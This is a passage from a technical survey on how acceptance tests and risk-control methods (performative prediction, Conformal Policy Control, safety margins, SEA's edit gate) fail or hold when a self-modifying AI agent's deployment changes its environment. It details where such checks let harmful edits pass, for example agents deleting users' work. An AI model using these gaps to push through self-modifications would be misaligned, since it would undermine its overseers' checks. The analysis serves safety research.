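Conversations with people are the hardest case, because nobody can restore a person to an earlier moment. Suppose A asked a user which of two files to change, and the user replied "the second one". If B changes both files without asking, the recorded reply no longer makes sense. The developer can still check B's next message after each recorded history to catch obvious faults, such as a wrong tool call. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) takes this limited approach with logged conversations. It evaluates the choice of tool and style separately at each turn, and does not claim to give an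 unbiased estimate of long-term value. A simulated user could keep the conversation going, but the result would depend on how well the simulation predicts people's replies to things that A never said.

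## When the environment responds to the agent: performative prediction

Reweighting and off-policy evaluation assume that the environment reacts to a given action as it did before. That assumption fails when people respond to the agent itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that charges some applicants a high interest rate because its model predicts that they may default. The higher rate makes default more likely, so the prediction helps to bring about the outcome. With a different model, the bank would charge different rates, and some of the applicants who defaulted would repay.

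### Performative risk, optimality and stability

Performative prediction treats the environment as a function, the distribution map, that turns each model into the distribution of data that arises when the model is in use. This is the D in D(A) and D(B). The map itself stays fixed, so deploying the same model twice gives the same distribution. Perdomo and colleagues measure performance by loss, where lower is better, and distinguish two kinds of average loss:

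- **Performative risk**, PR(A), is A's average loss on D(A).
- **Decoupled risk**, DPR(A, B), is B's average loss on D(A), the data that arise while A is in use.

An acceptance test on past data compares PR(A) with DPR(A, B), because all of its data come from D(A). With losses instead of scores,

tested gain = PR(A) − DPR(A, B)

before-and-after gain = PR(A) − PR(B).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the original model induces. So A is stable exactly when no candidate has a positive tested gain. In that case, a perfectly accurate acceptance test would reject every change to A.

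*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), points out that the data a model induces are enough to check whether it is stable, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data it would itself induce.

### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Before each toss, the forecaster sees a signal X, which is 1 or −1. The model has one parameter, t, and its forecast probability of heads is 0.5 + tX. The true probability is 0.5 + μX + εtX, where μ is the strength of the signal and ε is the strength of the response to the forecast. If μ and ε are both 0.2, a more confident forecast makes the coin more predictable. When t is 0.3 and X is 1, the forecast is 80% and the true probability is 76%.

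The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. While model t is in use, the true probability is 0.5 + bX, with b = 0.2 + 0.2t. On these tosses, a model with parameter s has an average loss of

DPR(t, s) = (0.25 − b²) + (s − b)².

The first term is the randomness of the coin and the second is the error in the forecast. Setting s = t gives the loss that a model causes when it is in use:

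PR(t) = 0.25 − 0.4t + 0.6t².

This is lowest at t = 1/3, where it is 0.1833. Suppose this optimal model is the incumbent. When X is 1, it gives heads a probability of 83%, but the true probability is 77%. The best model on the resulting data has s = b = 0.2667, which removes the forecast error. Its loss in the test is 0.1789, so it passes, even with unlimited data. But once it is in use, its less confident forecasts make the coin less predictable, and its loss rises to 0.1860.

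| Model in use (t) | Its loss in use | Best candidate on its data | Candidate's loss in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3333 | 0.1833 | 0.2667 | 0.1789 |
| 0.2667 | 0.1860 | 0.2533 | 0.1858 |
| 0.25 (limit) | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

Further updates approach the stable model, t = 0.25. Every one of them passes the test, and every one raises the actual loss.

Testing again after adoption doesn't reveal the mistake. On the data from the first update, the old model has a loss of 0.1922 and the new one 0.1860, so anyone relying on the test would keep the new model, even though a rollback would return the loss to 0.1833. The tested gain and the gain on the new tasks are both positive here, but the before-and-after gain is negative. The before-and-after gain is the right measure in this case because the model itself made the coin harder to predict.

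The test also rejects good changes. Once the stable model is in use, the optimal model would test at 0.1944 and fail.

Retraining helps from some starting points. If the first model has t = 0.2, which would be best if forecasts did not affect the coin, the next two updates lower the actual loss from 0.1940 to 0.1886 and then to 0.1877. The tests show an improvement whether the actual loss is rising or falling.

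The damage in this example is small, a rise of about 2% from the optimal model to the stable one. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.39, the rise would be 9%.

Reweighting the inputs can't correct the test, because X has the same distribution under every model. Every importance weight is 1, so the estimate for the first candidate stays at 0.1789. The chance of heads for a given X changes instead, falling from 76.7% to 75.3% when X is 1, so this is not covariate shift. Weighting pairs of signals and outcomes would give the correct loss of 0.1860, but calculating those weights requires knowing ε, which can't be estimated from one model's data. A coin unaffected by forecasts but with a stronger signal, μ = 0.267, would also give 76.7%. Data from two models would distinguish these explanations. With the first two models in the table, it would take about 8,200 tosses under each for the difference to reach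 two standard errors.

### When repeated retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, to measure how far the data move and work out when retraining converges. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Total variation distance ignores how far the probability moves. If every loan applicant's recorded income rises by one dollar, the total variation distance may be as large as 1, but the Wasserstein distance is one dollar.

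A distribution map has sensitivity ε if, for every pair of models with parameters θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖,

where W is the Wasserstein distance and ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary distance between the parameter vectors. The coin's sensitivity is 0.2, the strength of its response. If t changes by 0.1, the outcome changes in 2% of tosses.

The convergence theorem also requires the loss to be strongly convex and smooth. Strong convexity means that the loss curves upward in the parameters by at least some amount γ everywhere, and smoothness means that its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data. If each round replaces the model with the best one for the current data, a round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. When ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, and retraining converges to a single stable model from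 any starting point.

For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.2. The distance from the stable model falls from 0.083 to 0.017 in the first round. Near the threshold, convergence can be slow. With a factor of 0.95, the theorem's upper bound on the time the model takes to get a hundred times closer is about 92 rounds, or nearly eight years of monthly updates.

Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. A weak response therefore limits how bad a stable model can be. For the coin, with t between 0 and 1, the limit on the distance is 0.4, and the actual distance is 0.083.

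Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. In their simplest example, the outcome depends on whether the prediction reaches a threshold. Suppose a traffic service forecasts congestion on a road as a number from 0 to 1. If the forecast is at least 0.5, drivers avoid the road and the outcome is 0. Otherwise they all take it and the outcome is 1. No forecast is stable, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1. Each new forecast has a loss of 0 in the test and 1 in use. A constant forecast of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25 in use, but a forecast of 0 would beat it in the acceptance test and replace it. The retrained hospital alarm failed in a similar way, because acting on its predictions prevented the outcomes it predicted.

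Retraining can converge even when the theorem's condition fails. Perdomo and colleagues used 18,357 real credit records to simulate loan applicants who could change 3 of 10 features to look safer. Full retraining converged in a few rounds when the applicants' response was weak and diverged when it was strong. Updating the model by one gradient step at a time also converged for weak responses, even though none of the strengths they tried met the condition under which they had proved that this method converges.

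A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the threshold altogether. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when εβ/γ is only slightly above 1. The problem is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters. It is a worst-case result, so finding a stable model may still be easy in a particular deployment.

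### Mixtures of models and delayed responses

A developer can avoid this difficulty by choosing at random among several models. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, study no-regret algorithms, which update a model each round so that its average loss ends up almost as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight. They prove that a random choice among all the models from such a run is approximately stable, however the data respond. This means that no single model would have done noticeably better on the data that the random choice produces.

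In the traffic example, one such algorithm forecasts the average of all past outcomes instead of fitting only the latest ones. Because it keeps the old data, its forecasts approach 0.5 and its loss approaches 0.25, the best possible, whereas the loss from ordinary retraining stays at 1. But Farina and Perdomo note that stable solutions are not optimal in general. In the coin example, averaging would still lead the forecasts to settle at t = 0.25, which is stable but not optimal.

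This approach can require many deployments. A later paper by the same researchers, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), reduces the number to roughly d log(1/a), where d is the number of parameters and a is the accuracy required. That could mean dozens of deployments for an agent with ten adjustable settings, but billions for a model with billions of weights. The paper also proves that, at high accuracy, no method can do much better on the hardest problems. If εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the resulting mixture gives a single stable model.

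The algorithms in both papers require a convex loss, under which averaging the parameters of two models gives a model whose loss is no higher than the average of their losses. Without convexity, even approximately stable mixtures may not exist. Farina and Perdomo construct a case with a loss between 0 and 1 in which, for every mixture, some fixed model has a loss at least 0.25 lower.

A choice between two prompts or programs can have the same problem, because the two cannot be averaged. Suppose a company has two spam filters, and senders adapt to whichever one handles their mail, so that the other would have caught 10 percentage points more of their spam. If the first filter handles a share w of the mail, using the second on all the recorded spam would have caught 10w points more, and using the first on all of it would have caught 10(1 − w) points more. At least one of these numbers is 5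 or higher, so no mixture is stable.

So far, the response has depended only on the current model. Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj studied gradual responses in 2022, with the rule

Dₖ = (1 − α)Dₖ₋₁ + αD(θₖ),

where Dₖ is the distribution in period k and θₖ is the model then in use. If α is 0.2 and a period is a week, 20% of the eventual shift has occurred after one week, 59% after four weeks and 89% after ten.

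Farina and Perdomo extend their result to any dependence on past models, including the kind that Cai and colleagues rule out in their theory. A no-regret algorithm then produces a sequence of models that does about as well on the data that actually arrived as the best fixed model would have. This doesn't show what would have happened if that fixed model had been in use from the start. For example, if an agent loses users' trust through early mistakes, the fixed model is evaluated on data that already reflects that loss.

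### Performative reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent can change which states it reaches, but the rules of the environment stay fixed. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Debmalya Mandal, Stelios Triantafyllou and Goran Radanovic let the rules depend on the policy. Each policy π induces an environment M(π) with its own rewards and transition probabilities, which are the chances of reaching each state after each action. For example, if a reviewer starts skimming a coding agent's work because it has been reliable, the same bug is more likely to get through, so the transition probabilities have changed.

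A policy is stable if it is optimal in the environment it induces. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic proved that repeatedly optimizing a regularized objective converges to a stable policy when the rewards and transitions are not too sensitive to the policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses how to find the performatively optimal policy instead, which requires separate regularity conditions.

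*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) calls the sensitivity assumptions "hard to verify" and studies what mixtures of policies can achieve without them. A mixture is globally stable if no fixed policy would earn more, on average, in the environments that the mixture induces. Local stability, a weaker property, adds up the effects of single-step changes made in the states that the deployed policies reach, so it has the same limitation as a replay test.

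Mandal proves that an online algorithm gets arbitrarily close to local stability however the environment responds, but that global stability can be impossible. The counterexample is a "survival chain". Suppose it has ten stages with two possible actions at each, one safe and one that ends the run with a probability of 20%. The policy earns a reward only if it survives all ten stages. The environment has two versions, and the safe action is always action 1 in the first and action 2 in the second. The current policy always faces the version in which it does worse.

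A policy that chooses at random at every stage survives 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its runs, and no policy can do better. With a mixture of two nearly random policies, one leaning very slightly towards action 1 and the other towards action 2, each version of the environment occurs half the time. Changing the action at a single stage helps in one version about as much as it hurts in the other, so the mixture is almost exactly locally stable. But a policy that always chose action 1 would survive every run in the first version and 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, in the second, an average of 55%, so the mixture is not globally stable. Mandal's theorem implies that every mixture in this example has a gap of at least 6 percentage points.

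An acceptance test could also wrongly approve the 55% policy. In the environments that the mixture produced, the policy would show a gain of about 20 points. After adoption, only the second version would occur, and the survival rate would fall from 35% to 11%.

Mandal gets closer to global stability by assuming that transition probabilities stay within some range r of a reference, though they may change abruptly within that range. The remaining gap is then at most about gr/(1 − g)³, where g is the discount factor, the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current one. This guarantee is weak for long tasks. With g = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 20, but the bound at r = 0.02 is 152. At these values of g and reward, the bound is informative only if r is below about 0.0026.

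A lower bound shows that some gap can remain. In Mandal's example, every action succeeds half the time except one special action, which is slightly better while the policy rarely uses it and slightly worse once the policy uses it at least half the time. The learner doesn't know which action is special. With 20 actions, a range of 0.1 and at most 83 recorded runs, the expected gap is at least 1.25% of the maximum reward for some choice of the special action.

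Mandal concludes that the remaining gap is unavoidable. That conclusion goes a little beyond this theorem, which covers only learners with a limited number of runs. The survival chain does give a bound for any amount of data, but that bound shrinks with the square of r.

### Applying the theory to self-modifying agents

The definitions apply directly to agents made of code and prompts, because D(A) makes sense for them as well as for agents with numerical parameters. The counterexamples also apply, since one case is enough to show that passing a test doesn't guarantee a real improvement. The convergence theorem is much harder to use because it requires a strongly convex loss, exact retraining and a limit on sensitivity. A self-modifying language-model agent will rarely meet any of these conditions.

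Sensitivity compares how much the data shifts with the distance between two parameter vectors, but prompts and code have no obvious distance of this kind. Counting changed characters would be a poor substitute, because adding "not" to an instruction can reverse an agent's behavior, while reformatting a whole file may not affect it. Distance can mislead even for weights, since swapping two hidden units of a neural network, along with their connections, changes the parameter vector but not the output.

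A developer could instead measure the change in behavior without deploying the candidate, for example as the share of stored tasks on which the candidate and the incumbent act differently. Suppose five past modifications each changed the agent's behavior on 10% of tasks and moved the task distribution by between 0.01 and 0.03. The largest ratio of distribution shift to behavior change is then 0.3. If that were a true limit, a modification that changed behavior on 20% of tasks would move the distribution by at most 0.06.

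But sensitivity is an upper bound over all pairs of agents, so the largest ratio among five cases can easily be too low. The next modification might change something that users care about more, such as whether the agent asks before deleting files. Also, even with 10,000 tasks from each agent, the margin of sampling error would be larger than any of the five shifts. Past data can therefore suggest a value for sensitivity but can't guarantee it.

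In some settings no finite value exists. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, which assign extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. The actual graduation rate jumps at the cutoff. A company would create a similar jump if it let an agent merge code without review once its benchmark score passed 70%. If many users each have their own threshold, the combined response may be smoother.

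Stability is also the wrong goal for an agent that is trying to improve. When every candidate fails the acceptance test, the agent may have reached only a stable version, not its best one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a stable predictor can have the highest performative risk of all the available predictors, even if its forecasts match the observed frequencies in every group one could define.

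Suppose, for example, that a forecast is fully self-fulfilling, so whatever probability p the forecaster announces becomes the true probability. Every constant forecast is then stable and perfectly calibrated, with an average squared error of p(1 − p). This error is highest, at 0.25, when the forecaster announces 50%, and zero when the forecaster announces 0% or 100%. But the data from the 50% forecast look like tosses of a fair coin that nobody can influence. An acceptance test would keep that forecast indefinitely, because every alternative does worse on those tosses.

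## Acceptance rules that allow for the shift

An acceptance rule can allow for the shift by keeping the candidate's behavior close to the incumbent's, so that old data still predict the candidate's performance fairly well. It can also require a larger gain, to leave a margin for the environment's reaction.

A rule that makes no allowance for the shift is a useful baseline. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) describes an algorithm for search engines and similar systems that learns a new policy from the deployed policy's records. The algorithm estimates both policies' average reward by importance weighting and puts a confidence interval around each estimate. It switches to the new policy once that policy's lower bound reaches the deployed policy's upper bound. If each interval fails at most 5% of the time, a single comparison approves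 a worse policy with a probability of at most 10%. But the algorithm repeats the comparison after every interaction, and the paper's theorem covers each comparison separately, so the probability of approving a worse policy at some point can exceed 10%. The rule also does not account for users who search for different things because the results have improved.

### Small steps away from the incumbent

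Prinster and colleagues trace the idea of limiting behavior to Sham Kakade and John Langford, who showed in 2002 that a new policy's risk is at most the old policy's risk plus a penalty that grows with the distance between the two. Kakade and Langford's method, conservative policy iteration, therefore mixes the policies by taking the new policy's action with a small probability m at each step and the old policy's action otherwise.

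The earlier example of the bug-reproducing script shows why this helps. There, A fixes 61% of bugs and B only 50%, although B's choices look 7 points better when weighted by how often A reaches each state. The mixed policy's success rate, in percent, is

61 + 7m − 18m².

The 7m term is the gain that A's records predict. The 18m² term is the loss from runs in which the mixed policy follows B twice, first writing the script and then polishing it for too long. When m is small, the loss is much smaller than the gain. The mixture beats A for any m between 0 and 0.39, and its largest advantage is about 0.7 points, at m = 0.19.

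Trust-region methods, which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, limit the divergence between the old and new action probabilities at each update. In both cases, the limit is hard to choose. A divergence limit doesn't correspond to a particular failure rate, so developers usually find a good value by trying several in use. In the example, developers couldn't tell from the predicted gain of 7 points that the mixture becomes harmful above 0.39. These methods also deal only with the new states an agent reaches, and assume that the tasks stay the same.

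### Conformal Policy Control

Conformal Policy Control, a method by Prinster and colleagues, lets the developer state a limit directly, such as "at most 3% of actions may destroy a user's work". It builds on conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past cases with known outcomes (calibration data) to keep the chance of an error on the next case below a chosen level.

Ordinary conformal methods assume that the next case resembles the past ones. Conformal Policy Control instead handles feedback covariate shift, in which the new covariate distribution depends on the data already observed. For example, an agent that learns from last month's results acts differently this month, so this month's records depend on last month's. The method corrects for this with the importance weights described earlier, which the agent can calculate from the two policies.

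The method needs an incumbent whose average loss is within the tolerance, records of its actions and their losses, a candidate, and an upper limit on the loss from any action. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a cap K and build a restrained policy. This policy gives each action the smaller of B's probability and K times A's probability, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A very small K reproduces A, and a very large one reproduces B.
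2. Reweight A's records to estimate the restrained policy's average loss. Because the outcome of the next action is unknown, add an imaginary record with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight.
3. Start with a small K and raise it until the estimate exceeds the tolerance. Keep the last K that passed.
4. Deploy the restrained policy by rejection sampling. B proposes an action, and the agent accepts it with a probability of K times A's probability divided by B's (or always, if that number is above 1). After a rejection, B proposes again.

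The search goes from low to high values of K because the loss may not rise steadily with K, so a bold policy might appear to pass even though a more cautious one had failed.

Suppose a coding agent has three ways to make a change, with the invented numbers below.

| Action | A | B | Restrained policy (K = 5) | Chance of destroying work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit files in place | 90% | 50% | 58.8% | 1% |
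| Run a script over many files | 9% | 30% | 35.3% | 2% |
| Delete and regenerate files | 1% | 20% | 5.9% | 20% |
| Average loss | 1.3% | 5.1% | 2.5% | |

B exceeds a tolerance of 3%, so high-confidence policy improvement would reject it and keep A. Conformal Policy Control can deploy a restrained version of B. With K at 5, the agent accepts all of B's proposals to edit or run a script, but only a quarter of its proposals to delete and regenerate files. The imaginary record makes the test stricter when data are scarce. With 1,000 typical records, it adds about 0.6 percentage points and takes the estimate just over 3%, so a K of 5 would fail. With 10,000 records, the same K would pass.

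Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss is at most

a + max(a, M − a) × η,

where a is the tolerance, M is the largest possible loss and η is the average relative change in K when one record replaces another. If a is 3%, M is 1 and η is 1%, the limit is about 4%. A K that depends only slightly on individual records can therefore still raise the limit by a third.

The theorem requires exact weights, which account for every order in which the past policies could have produced the records. Even 20 records have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. In practice, the method treats the records as if they came from one mixture of the past policies, and the theorem doesn't cover this approximation.

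The guarantee limits the expected loss, averaged over both the calibration data and the tasks. A 3% limit would therefore be met even if nine deployments in ten had a loss of 1% and the tenth had a loss of 21%.

More importantly for self-induced shift, the method depends on a stationary environment, which Prinster and colleagues assume in a footnote. The mix of tasks and the consequences of each action must stay the same. Suppose users come to trust B and stop making backups. Deleting and regenerating files then destroys work more than 20% of the time, and no reweighting of A's records can reveal this.

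The method has two further limits for self-modifying agents. First, if B has a new tool that A never used, K times A's probability is zero, so the restrained policy can never use the tool. Second, the method has trouble with long runs. The successful runs that Zhu and colleagues analyzed were typically about 10⁹⁹ times as likely under the trained agent as under the old one, so rejection sampling would almost never accept such runs if each whole run counted as one action. If each step counted as an action, the agent's own behavior would change which states it reaches, violating the method's assumption that these stay the same.

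Prinster and colleagues report three main experiments. The first tests a related method that chooses a threshold instead of a policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older language model, had answered about 4,850 medical questions, and the method set how much confidence a claim needed to stay in an answer. A stricter threshold doesn't always help. If an answer has four claims and the only false one has the second-highest confidence, keeping just the top two raises the share of false claims from 25% to 50%. Across 25 random splits of the data, the average share of false claims stayed at or below every target tested. The method also kept at least as many true claims as the methods it was compared with.

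The second experiment does test policy control. A learner chose which records to learn from in three datasets, on robot arms, airfoil noise and healthcare use. An artificial rule forbade some of the records. With a tolerance of 20%, the rate of forbidden choices stayed within the tolerance while prediction error fell. In some cases, the error ended up lower than without any control.

In the third, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed strings of 32 symbols, an artificial stand-in for designing biological molecules, and learned from the results after each round. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules for a valid string. The method kept this rate near the chosen level. Tolerances above 60% led to slightly better strings than no control did, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations. But tolerances that high are far too loose to count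 as safety limits.

The last two experiments involved real feedback, since each round's data changed the next round's policy. But a given record or string always had the same result, so neither experiment could show what happens when the environment reacts.

### Limiting the risk of each deployment

*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) addresses the weakness of an average guarantee. The method is meant to keep the risk of each deployed policy below the tolerance with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The developer supplies a fallback policy whose risk is already acceptable and a finite list of candidates, for example versions of B that differ in how randomly they act.

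Choosing from a list creates its own risk. If 20 candidates are unsafe and each has an independent 5% chance of looking safe, at least one will look safe 64% of the time. The method therefore adds a margin that covers the largest underestimate of risk anywhere on the list:

1. Estimate each candidate's risk by reweighting the old records, again with a worst-case value for the next outcome.
2. Multiply each record's contribution to the estimation error by a random number, and note the largest resulting error among the candidates. Repeat this many times and take the 90th percentile as the margin.
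3. Keep only the candidates whose estimated risk plus the margin is within the tolerance. Deploy one of them, or the fallback if none is left.

Guo and colleagues also calculate the weights differently. They tabulate the probability that each past policy, and the candidate, gives to each recorded action, then rescale the table until every row and column adds up to 1. This is still an approximation, but it accounts for which policies could have produced which records.

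The guarantee is asymptotic. As the number of rounds grows, the probability of exceeding the tolerance falls to the chosen level or below, but the theorem gives no exact bound for a particular number of records. The theory also assumes that tasks arrive independently from one fixed distribution and that every policy gives every action at least some minimum probability, which again excludes new tools.

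In a breast cancer task, the limit on the rate of missed cancers was 4%, and each of the 500 runs began with only 50 records. In a stock-picking task, the policy could choose the worst stock at most 10% of the time. In a third task, a language model had to keep its error rate on safety questions below 10% by declining to answer some of them. The method had the lowest risk in all three and stayed within the limit at least as often as required (90% of the time in the first two tasks and 80% in the third).

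These results support the method's control of sampling error, but again they don't support using it when the environment reacts. The patient data and stock prices came from existing datasets. The language model's versions followed a preset sequence, so its answers had no effect on the next version.

### A safety margin for a reacting pedestrian

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) allows for an environment that responds to the agent. Its main example is a self-driving car that passes a pedestrian. The car predicts the pedestrian's path and keeps a minimum distance from every point within a radius r of the predicted position. A smaller radius allows a more direct route. But taking that route may change how the pedestrian moves, in which case the data supporting the smaller radius no longer apply.

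The method bounds this reaction with a sensitivity constant, ε. If the steering and acceleration in two plans never differ by more than u, the pedestrian's position under the two plans never differs by more than εu. This bound is stricter than a sensitivity bound on a distribution map because it applies to each individual path, given the same starting position and intentions.

Multiplying ε by the change in the plan gives the extra safety radius:

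1. Drive with the current plan many times. For each run, record the pedestrian's largest distance from the predicted path.
2. Take a high percentile of these distances, q. For 90% safety with 95% confidence and 1,000 runs, q is the 939th smallest distance.
3. Choose a new radius of at least q + ε × (the change in the plan), and work out the new plan with it.
4. Drive with the new plan and repeat.

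Step 3 is circular, because the new plan depends on the new radius. The car can search for a radius that satisfies the condition. Alternatively, the developer can assume a limit on how much the plan changes per meter of radius. Multiplying that limit by ε gives a number κ, the most that the pedestrian's path can move per meter of change in the radius. If q is no larger than the current radius r, the smallest allowed new radius is

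(q + κr)/(1 + κ).

Suppose r is 2 meters, q is 1.1 meters and κ is 0.5. The new radius is then 1.4 meters. Because the radius shrinks by 0.6 meters, the pedestrian's path can move by at most 0.3 meters, and the new radius exceeds q by exactly that amount. If q is larger than r, the new radius is (q − κr)/(1 − κ), which requires κ to be below 1.

If a plan satisfying the constraints exists, the theorem guarantees, with 95% confidence over the draw of calibration data, that the next plan will be safe at least 90% of the time. The confidence level applies to each update separately, so over 20 updates the 5% risks could add up to 100%. A long sequence therefore needs a shrinking error budget like that of the Statistical Gödel Machine. The method also needs a first radius that is already safe, and that radius can be very large.

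Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the radius converges if κ is below 1/3 and the calibration error vanishes. Each update multiplies the distance from the final radius by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is below 1 only when κ is below 1/3. The final radius covers the pedestrian's behavior under the plan it produces at exactly the chosen safety level, and no smaller radius would do so as long as κ is below 1. By contrast, the stable forecast in the biased-coin example had a higher loss than the optimal one.

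In a simulation with 1,000 runs per update, the pedestrian moved away from the car, but the prediction did not account for this reaction. The radius settled at about 0.78, the car's route improved, and the safety rate stayed at the 90% target. In a version that recalibrated after each update but left out the margin, the pedestrian almost never stayed within the predicted area during the early updates, but did so more often once the radius stabilized. Two other methods that never updated their calibration kept a radius of about 0.54 and almost never covered the pedestrian's path. The safety guarantee no longer holds when the pedestrian leaves the predicted area, although this doesn't always lead to a collision.

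In the second simulation, one drone flew among five others. The radius fell from 8 meters to 3.8 after one update and to about 1 after five, while the drone's reward rose from about 1.6 to 2.7. κ was 0.6, so convergence is possible outside the range that the theorem covers. But the simulation provides little evidence about the value of the margin, because every method, including those without one, avoided all collisions. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions and barely changed their behavior when the first drone's plan changed.

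A formal upper limit on ε can be hard to use for long runs because it depends partly on how much of a displacement in the pedestrian's position carries over to the next step. If 90% carries over, the relevant sum over 50 steps is about 10. If displacements grow by 10% at each step, the sum is about 1,160 and the margin is useless. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe how to estimate ε from data instead, but the guarantee then holds only if the estimate is high enough.

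The margin also covers only reactions within a run, because the proof assumes that the pedestrian starts from the same position under both plans, with intentions drawn from the same distribution. The margin doesn't cover pedestrians who learn that the car always stops and begin crossing elsewhere. The equivalent for a coding agent would be users who bring different tasks because the agent has improved.

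### A margin for changes to prompts and tools

Sengupta's system, SEA, applies a similar margin to a coding agent that edits its own prompts and tool settings. (Jagerman and colleagues' algorithm has the same name but is unrelated.) SEA runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same batch of tasks, with matching random seeds. It calculates a lower confidence bound on the candidate's average gain, using a confidence level that accounts for earlier attempts. It adopts the edit if

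lower bound − ε × W(rewards of B, rewards of A) ≥ −h.

Here W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of rewards, ε is the sensitivity and h is a small tolerated loss. If A's own rewards have been drifting, the system widens the sampling margin. If an edit has too little evidence behind it, the system keeps the incumbent.

The correction is easy to calculate, but it doesn't measure a shift in tasks. Both versions worked on the same tasks, so the distance measures only how differently they scored. An edit that makes the agent unpleasant to use but leaves its scores on that batch unchanged has a distance of zero and gets no margin, even if it drives many users away.

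For right-or-wrong scores, the Wasserstein distance is the difference between the two success rates. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, the first candidate's tested gain was 10 points and the second's was 7. With ε at 0.5, the rule subtracts 5 points from the first and 3.5 from the second. The first candidate gets the larger margin even though it needed none, since its gain was still 10 points on the new tasks. The second candidate's gain fell by 9 points, to −2.

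Raising ε can't fix this. On any scoring scale, the distance between two sets of rewards is at least as large as the difference between their averages. The corrected bound is therefore at most (1 − ε) times the measured gain, minus the sampling margin. If ε is 1 or more, no improvement can have a corrected bound above zero, and covering the second candidate's 9-point fall would take an ε of about 1.3.

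ε also has a different role in Sengupta's rule than in performative prediction, where it multiplies the distance between two agents to limit how far the data move. In Sengupta's rule, it multiplies a distance between rewards that the system has already measured. A bound on the first relationship doesn't imply one on the second.

Sengupta leaves open whether the rule is safe under the shift an edit causes, partly because the correction needs a known upper limit on ε. Sengupta sets this limit by hand because the system has no way to estimate it with a guarantee during use.

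The experiments also provide no evidence about the correction. Sengupta left this gate out of the full system's live runs on SWE-bench Verified because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for the rest of the system combined. The gate accepted no edits in a separate test where it was the only part switched on. That run solved 36 of 52 tasks, and a control run solved 29. Sengupta attributes the difference to chance, since the gate had changed nothing. Even if it had accepted an edit, the benchmark tasks were fixed and couldn't have changed in response.

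### Comparing and combining the methods

| Method | Shift it covers | What the developer must know in advance | What happens if that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy iteration and trust regions | New states within a task | How large a step is safe | A change that looks good on old data can reduce performance |
| Conformal Policy Control (Prinster and colleagues) | The agent's own change in actions | The incumbent's risk is acceptable, both policies' action probabilities are correct, and tasks and consequences stay the same | Average loss can exceed the limit without any sign of it in the old data |
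| High-probability risk control (Guo and colleagues) | The agent's own change in actions | As above, plus a safe fallback policy and enough records | The risk can exceed the limit more often than the chosen probability allows |
| Robust conformal planning (Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues) | Reactions to the agent within a run | A safe first radius and an upper limit on sensitivity | If the limit is too low, plans can be unsafe; if it is too high, they are needlessly cautious |
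| SEA's corrected rule (Sengupta) | No measured shift in tasks, only a difference in scores on the same tasks | A sensitivity value | If it is too low, harmful edits can pass; at 1 or above, no gain stays positive |

None of these rules measures how the candidate will change the tasks people bring. Cai and colleagues' advance bound covers that change, but the developer has to supply the bound.

A developer could obtain such a bound by combining a limit on behavior with a margin for reactions. Suppose, in the example of the agent that may delete files, that the task distribution moves by at most 0.05 times the total variation distance between the old and new action probabilities. With K at 5, that distance is 0.31, so the reaction can add up to 1.6 points to the average loss of 2.5%. The total could then reach about 4%, which is over the 3% tolerance. With K at 2, the distance is 0.19 and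 the average loss is 1.8%. The reaction adds at most 0.9 points, which keeps the total within the tolerance at 2.7% or less (ignoring sampling error).

A tighter cap here reduces both the agent's own risk and the reaction to it, but the agent then uses less of what B has learned. The calculation also depends on the assumed figure of 0.05, and A's records alone aren't enough to check it.

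## Testing during and after deployment

A live trial gives the first direct evidence of how people respond to the candidate, B. B encounters the states that its own actions lead to, and the developer can see which tasks real users bring to it. But while B handles only a small share of the work, its environment is still mostly the one that the incumbent, A, produced.

### A staged release

A typical release has five steps:

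1. Assign a random 5% of users to B and keep the rest on A.
2. Compare the groups' success rates and complaints, and the number and kind of tasks each group submits.
3. If B does better, raise its share in stages, for example to 20%, 50% and 100%.
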